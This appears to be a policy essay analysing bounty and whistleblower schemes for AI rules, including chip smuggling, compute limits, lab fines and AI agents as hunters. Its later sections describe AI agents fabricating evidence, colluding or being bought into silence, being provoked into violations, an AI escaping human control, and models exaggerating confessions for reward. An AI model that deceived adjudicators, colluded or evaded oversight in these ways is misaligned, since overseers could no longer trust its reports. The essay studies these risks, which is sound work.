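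The profit was tiny because the vulnerable contracts held little money. At $1.22 per attempt, searching a $50 million bounty fund for flaws would be worthwhile if the chance of success were better than one in 41 million. AI models have also improved since then. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, a test that includes exploiting known flaws in smart contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited them about 70 percent of the time, compared with about a third for GPT-5, released six months earlier.

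The fund's developers can run the same search before depositing any money. But attackers can search again whenever a better model appears, and if nobody can change the contract, any flaw the developers missed will still be there. Giving someone the power to repair or pause the contract solves this problem, but that person could then block a legitimate bounty or take the money. A safer compromise is to keep most of the fund elsewhere and delay large withdrawals so that people can object, though someone would then have to judge the objections.

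Anyone who controlled 65 percent of the staked tokens could report innocent companies, vote to confirm the reports and collect the bounties from the fund. Even perfect code would not prevent this, because the smart contract would be making each payment as its designers intended.

Automation therefore speeds up payment but leaves the oracle to decide what happened, which is the hardest part of a court's work. Courts make mistakes too, but they can hear witnesses, exclude judges who have a stake in the case and punish bribery. A token vote has none of these protections unless its designers add them. If a court later finds that the voters were wrong, it may have to recover the money from an anonymous recipient.

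## What would bounties for AI violations have to overcome?

A bounty program needs violations that hunters can prove and offenders who can pay, no matter who judges the reports. Campaigners have proposed bounties against the development of more powerful AI in general. The U.S. Congress has considered them for the much narrower offense of smuggling AI chips.

### Fining people who advance AI

In one version of the broad proposal, Arkansas would impose a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and give the money to whoever reported them. An employee who turned in 1,000 colleagues would collect $1 million. Few people can do this work alone, and people capable of it usually have other good careers open to them, so fear of one disloyal colleague might persuade many to leave the field. The proposal borrows Hanson's fine-insured bounty, in which insurers pay the fines. An insurer could charge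 more to someone who had bought a lot of AI chips, even if nobody could yet prove an offense. The $1,000 is only an illustration, and the same reasoning supports a much higher fine.

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* applies the same design to AI labs. The first person to expose a violation would collect the fines, and the lab's insurers would audit the lab closely to avoid paying them. The rules would probably ban training more powerful models but allow existing models and products built on them. The proposal deliberately leaves the exact definition "a little fuzzy."

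Extinction Bounties is right that a large AI project is hard to hide, because it needs expensive equipment and many specialists, any of whom might report it. The plan's vague definition of a violation is a much weaker part. The paper acknowledges that large fines and poorly defined violations could frighten researchers away from legitimate work, including AI safety. Its main answer to false reports is that only a conviction earns the bounty, which discourages baseless accusations but not convincing forgeries. A vague rule makes both problems worse, because neither researchers nor bounty hunters can predict what a court will call a violation.

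### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of these chips into China, and BIS often does not know when or where. In one case, the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The scheme was discovered only when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip.

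The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the government pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the fine it collects. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and could ban people who repeatedly sent reports that weren't credible. Foreigners could collect awards, which matters because most of the violations happen abroad.

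The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The legislation was still pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026), and there seems to be no record of a House vote since.

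The awards could be large, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. A $100 million sale could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. IAPS estimates that if TSMC had to pay a $1 billion fine over the Huawei case, whoever discovered it could have received $300 million. The firm that took the chip apart did so without any such award, so the state may need to offer far less than $300 million for this kind of work.

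IAPS considers it very unlikely that anyone would stage violations to collect awards, because the money for each award would come from the wrongdoer. That safeguard is weaker when the person who arranges the offense doesn't pay the fine. A hunter could persuade a salesperson at a large server company to ship $100 million of chips to a front company, then report the sale. The server company would pay the fine, and the hunter might receive $60 million. The bill denies awards for information obtained through a crime, which might disqualify this hunter, but only if BIS found out who arranged the order.

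IAPS also describes an earlier version of the bill that would have paid awards only when penalties exceeded $1 million. The Senate's text has no such minimum, so bounty hunters would have more reason to report small violations. BIS would still have to assess each report within 60 days.

### Laws that protect whistleblowers without paying them

Most legislation for AI whistleblowers protects their jobs and offers no bounty. California's main law of this kind, SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

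An older California law already protected employees who report violations of any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this left out employees who discover a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 addresses this gap, but the draft LawAI analyzed covered only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in damage, in one of four specified ways. If a lab hid evidence that its model could help terrorists with conventional explosives, an employee who reported it would probably have had no protection under that draft.

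Trade secret law has a similar gap. Federal law gives employees immunity when they confidentially disclose a company's trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a dangerous but legal project may not have that immunity.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the bill offers no awards because Congress usually adds them when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. To fund bounties from fines, Congress would first have to create an offense that carries a fine.

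Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill may not protect outside researchers who test a lab's models. It covers the lab's employees and contractors, but a researcher who works for an independent organization may be neither. Labs often let these researchers test a model before release, and they may notice that a lab has published only its favorable results or designed a test to make a model look less capable.

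Job protection can make a bounty program cheaper. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, a manager who would lose $5 million through retaliation needed a $12.5 million reward to report when the penalty for a failed report was $2.5 million. If the manager could recover $4 million of that loss in court, the reward needed would fall to $4.5 million by the same calculation.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) samples well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. At least 87 percent appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, while money played a part in 27 percent of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI program pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fine.

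The sample contains only famous people who exposed something, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It therefore cannot show how many employees who stayed silent would have spoken up for a reward. It does suggest that an AI program should be designed mainly for insiders who expect their employers to punish them.

### Which rules could a hunter prove?

The next table sorts possible AI rules by how easily a hunter could prove a violation.

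| Rule | Evidence | Who could forge or distort it | Could code judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips must stay in approved places | Replies to location checks, inspections, shipping records | An owner who copies a chip's secret key or moves chips before an inspection | It can verify a fast reply, but not why a reply is late or missing |
| Training must stay below a set amount of computing power | Data-center logs, customer records, electricity use | The data center and the developer, especially together | It can add up signed records, but cannot tell whether they are complete |
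| Developers must test a model before releasing it | A signed test report | A developer that tests a different model, or an assessor who wants to please it | It can check that a report exists, but not that the tests were good |
| Nobody may develop "unsafe" AI | Internal messages, test results, expert opinion | Either side, by selecting documents and experts | No |

Violations of chip location rules come closest to the kind of offense that a blockchain can punish. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026, would require location verification for advanced AI chips, according to American Compass. As of November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill. The chipmaker Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could implement the tracking, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

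One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key that identifies it.

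A fast reply can clear an owner of smuggling, but a slow or missing one does not prove guilt, because the network may be congested or the chip switched off. Legislators could make the missed reply itself an offense and let a smart contract take a small fine from the owner's deposit. Like Ethereum's slashing, this would probably punish many accidents. It would also leave bounty hunters little to do, since the server already records which chips have not replied.

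The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that companies could move chips before an inspection if they knew when it was coming. An employee who saw the chips leave would then be a useful bounty hunter.

A chip in an approved country may still belong to a company that is barred from buying it. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales to companies headquartered in China, a newly created Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner. Suppliers could then ship to Megaspeed without a license. Investigators still have to determine whether Nvidia knew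 that Megaspeed was a front for Chinese owners, and the number of chips that went to China remains unknown. A location check could have found any chips in China but could not have shown who controlled those that stayed in Southeast Asia.

The amount of computing power used to train a model is harder to prove. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the training time. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the legal limit is 10²⁶, a developer that divides its training among four such data centers exceeds it, but the records from each data center account for less than a third of the limit.

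The developer's engineers would know the total, but outsiders would need records from all four operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. The resulting records are useful, but the operator keeps them and may want to protect a large customer. If the operator and developer cooperate, they can forge the records, which makes them what Khalil and colleagues call soft evidence.

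If a rule only requires a signed report, it is easy to check whether a developer has tested a model. The report could include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, to show which version the assessor tested. But a developer could satisfy this rule with easy tests. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) therefore calls for licensed outside organizations to assess whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. A hunter could easily prove that a developer had no such assessment, but would need expert witnesses to prove that an assessment was bad.

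"Unsafe" development is the hardest offense to prove. The text from Rep. Trahan's office defines catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is more precise than a vague ban, but experts can disagree about whether the same model creates such a risk. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to misbehave in order to study them, and a bounty hunter could present the results as proof of a dangerous project. Token voters would have no better way to settle these disputes than the experts, and could earn more by guessing what other voters believed.

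### What a lab would pay for silence

In the earlier calculations, a guilty target that keeps a case quiet saves only the fine, F. An AI lab could also lose a training run, months of sales or the right to release a model. If its total loss, including the fine, is L and the bounty is B, the lab and a hunter can share L − B by settling privately. A bounty equal to the fine no longer prevents this deal, because L is larger than F.

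L could be very large. If a lab worth $1.75 trillion were fined $1 billion and the conviction also reduced its value by 1 percent, it would lose another $17.5 billion. The table below shows how many independent witnesses it would take before buying their silence cost the lab as much as a conviction.

| Bounty | Lab loses only the $1 billion fine | Lab also loses 1% of its value | Lab also loses 10% of its value |
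|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 1,850 | 17,600 |
| $50 million | 20 | 370 | 3,520 |
| $300 million | 4 | 62 | 587 |

If only five people could prove the offense, the bounty would have to be $3.7 billion to prevent a deal in the 1 percent case. That is nearly four times the fine, so taxpayers would have to supply the rest. A bounty above the fine would also give hunters a reason to create offenses.

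A listed company would struggle to hide $18 billion in payments. It could more easily give five witnesses $310 million each, about $1.6 billion in total, and disguise the money as retention bonuses. But other people would still have to approve the bonuses, and any of them might then become a witness.

Owning shares in the lab can give employees a financial reason to stay silent, even without a deal to do so. If an employee owns $20 million of the lab's shares and a report would halve their price, reporting would cost the employee $10 million even if the lab didn't retaliate. Selling the shares first could be illegal insider trading. If the lab fires employees, they may also lose shares they have not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the federal bill explicitly protect these shares, because courts have not settled whether employees can recover them.

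### Fines that no insurer could pay

Raising the fine to match the possible harm creates a different problem, because the fine could reach trillions of dollars. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a human life at $10 million and counts 8.2 billion people. On those figures, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone causes an expected harm of $82 billion, and one with a one-in-10,000 chance causes $8.2 trillion. These amounts ignore future generations, and Hanson's formula would increase them further by dividing them by the chance of catching the offender.

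*Extinction Bounties* concedes that nobody could credibly impose such fines. The estimates behind them also depend almost entirely on a probability nobody knows how to measure, so two reasonable courts could set fines that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The project's alternative is to fine each person involved $1 million, on the theory that talented people with other options would not risk it. But an employer could promise to reimburse them. If the $1.75 trillion lab had 5,000 employees, reimbursing all of them for one fine each would cost $5 billion, about 0.3 percent of its value. Extinction Bounties therefore suggests allowing repeated fines, possibly every day. At $5 billion a day, the fines would equal the lab's value in 350 days.

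Daily fines give hunters a reason to wait. Suppose the first report ends the project, the hunter receives the whole fine, and there is a 5 percent chance each day that someone else reports first. The hunter does best to wait until day 19, when the bounty reaches $95 billion. Meanwhile, the lab continues the work the bounty was supposed to stop.

Insurance works poorly for this kind of risk. A car insurer with 5,000 clients does not expect them all to crash on the same day, but a court that finds a lab's project illegal could convict all its employees at once. If an insurer thought there was a 10 percent chance of this, covering a single day's fine would cost it $500 million on average. Insurers might refuse to cover any lab whose work might violate a vague rule, and this would let them decide what research could go ahead.

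Hanson would require everyone to carry insurance. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leaves open whether insurance should be required, and proposes jail for people who cannot pay. Jail may deter employees, but it earns bounty hunters nothing, so they would prefer to pursue rich people and insured companies.

Large fines on individuals also make it more profitable to frame innocent people. A hunter who falsely accused everyone at the lab could earn $5 billion for a single day's alleged offense. If the court wrongly convicted 5 percent of the time, the penalty for a failed report would have to be at least $263 million to deter the lie. The accused employees might not know whether the lab's total computing power exceeded the limit, and so might be unable to disprove forged records. A junior engineer should not be fined over a fact that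 only the lab's managers could know.

### Developers in other countries

A lab could avoid these rules by moving to another country. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* favors a treaty under which countries ban the same activities, but suggests that a smaller coalition, or the United States alone, could still achieve a lot. The United States already punishes some bribery and financial crime committed abroad. It could fine foreign developers who did business with Americans and pay foreigners who reported them.

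Bounties could work against a foreign company with American customers or bank accounts. They would do little against a developer that has neither and is supported by its own government, because that government would not collect the fine and might treat the bounty hunter as a spy. *Extinction Bounties* argues that the policy would be very unlikely to cause a war because it would affect only a few thousand leading researchers. But a government may care a great deal about those researchers if it believes its security depends on their work.

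Chip smuggling has a simpler version of the same problem. IAPS notes that the middlemen are often small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may be unable to collect fines from them, which would leave bounty hunters little reason to report them. The program would work better against server makers and distributors headquartered in the United States.

### AI agents as hunters

AI agents could search shipping records, company registers and technical papers much faster than people can. Under the Senate's chip bill, only an individual can receive an award, so a person would have to submit what an agent found. That person could be responsible for thousands of reports they had never checked.

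Some agents would probably invent evidence. Suppose one agent does so in 1 percent of its investigations and another in 50 percent. If each files 10,000 reports, the adjudicator receives 100 dishonest reports from the first and 5,000 from the second.

Hunters would also choose which agent to use. If fabricated reports sometimes succeeded and failed reports cost nothing, a hunter could earn more with an agent that cheated than with an honest one. The hunter could truthfully say they had believed the agent, which would make a perjury charge difficult.

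Training could make this problem worse. An agent trained to win bounties might learn to make claims the adjudicator accepts, whether or not they are true. An adjudicator that is a program would be especially easy to practice against.

AI agents might also make it easier to buy silence. If 20 people each have a 5 percent chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is about 64 percent. Twenty copies of one AI model with the same instructions and evidence may all make the same choice, which would make the chance close to 5 percent. If they all acted alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 35 percent.

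If a target finds an argument or a payment that persuades one copy of an AI hunter not to report, it could use it on every other copy. Groups of AI agents have also coordinated with each other without permission. If the agents work inside the lab that built them, the lab can change their instructions or retrain them not to report. A program that relied on AI hunters would need models from several developers, and none should come from the target.

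### AI agents as targets

An AI agent can also break a rule, for example by entering a computer system without permission. The agent has no money, so the company that runs it would have to pay the fine. A bounty hunter could cheaply entrap the agent by provoking it until it breaks the rule. Suppose this works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs the hunter 10 cents. The hunter can then produce a violation for $100 on average. With a $10,000 bounty, that is far more profitable than looking for violations that have already happened.

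Finding new ways to make an AI agent misbehave is useful, but it resembles a bug bounty more than law enforcement. The company could pay a modest reward for each one. The state should fine the company only for violations that the hunter did not provoke, which would require records of what the hunter told the agent.

Researchers have also tried paying AI models to report themselves. The argument is that an early AI with harmful goals might have only a small chance of escaping human control. If it had a 1 percent chance of gaining something it valued at 100 units, an honest offer worth more than one unit could persuade it to confess instead.

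In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence that they were misaligned, meaning that their goals or behavior conflicted with what their developers intended. They questioned each model five times and promised to spend its share as the model requested. Two Google models reported themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so once, saying users could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times, reporting faults such as making up facts.

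Finlinson and West accepted all six reports as valid but minor. They honored Gemini 2.5 Pro's request to donate its share to alignment research and used Gemini 2.0 Flash's share to justify testing it for stereotypes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic admitted some of the same faults but did not call them misalignment, so the difference may reflect how companies train their models to use that word.

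In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the bounty itself as a problem because it rewarded a model for making its faults sound important and new. If many models learned to do this, researchers could waste time on exaggerated confessions and miss serious ones. This answer may have been exaggerated too, since Finlinson and West had promised to value evidence of scheming more highly.

The experiment shows that some models will confess when offered money, but not that the money caused the confessions. Finlinson and West did not compare the offer with an unpaid request, and nobody knew which models had hidden goals. A better test would train some models to have a hidden goal, leave others unchanged, and measure how a reward affected the rates of true and false confessions.

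### The case for a limited scheme

A narrower scheme could avoid many of these problems. It would cover only offenses that a hunter can prove with records, such as shipping chips to a forbidden buyer, lying to a regulator about computing power, or releasing a model without a required assessment. The company would pay the fine, so employees would not be penalized for decisions they did not make. Inspectors and outside assessors would still judge whether a project is safe.

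A government agency would investigate each report, and a court would hear disputes. This would be slower than paying bounties automatically, but investigators could ask who arranged a suspicious sale, trace a front company's owners and obtain records from several data centers. A named person would have to sign each report under penalty of perjury and disclose any use of AI. A small deposit could discourage people from submitting thousands of reports without reading them.

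A cap on the bounty would limit the reward for lying and for letting an offense grow, but it has to be high enough to compensate a well-paid insider for reporting. Suppose an employee who reports would lose $5 million in earnings and $20 million in shares, and the court convicts guilty companies 70 percent of the time. The bounty must be at least $25 million / 0.7, or about $36 million, so a $40 million cap would be enough. If false reports succeed 5 percent of the time, a penalty of about $2.1 million when they fail would deter them under that cap. With a $300 million bounty, the penalty would have to be $15.8 million.

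A lab that could lose billions could pay employees more than a $40 million bounty to stay silent. But the moral motives that Beri and Baker found suggest that some employees would refuse any offer. If 20 people can prove an offense and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing every offer, the chance that all of them accept is about 1 percent, although a lab could try to keep people who might refuse away from secret projects. For employees who would refuse, the bounty only has to make up for what they would lose by reporting.

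To catch offenses that only two or three loyal executives know about, the state would still need inspectors to examine labs that nobody has reported. The inspectors could also look for unusual bonuses to people who knew about a project, and the law could void any agreement to keep evidence from the government. BIS could try much of this first with chip smuggling, which is already illegal, leaves shipping records and is the subject of a reward the Senate has approved.
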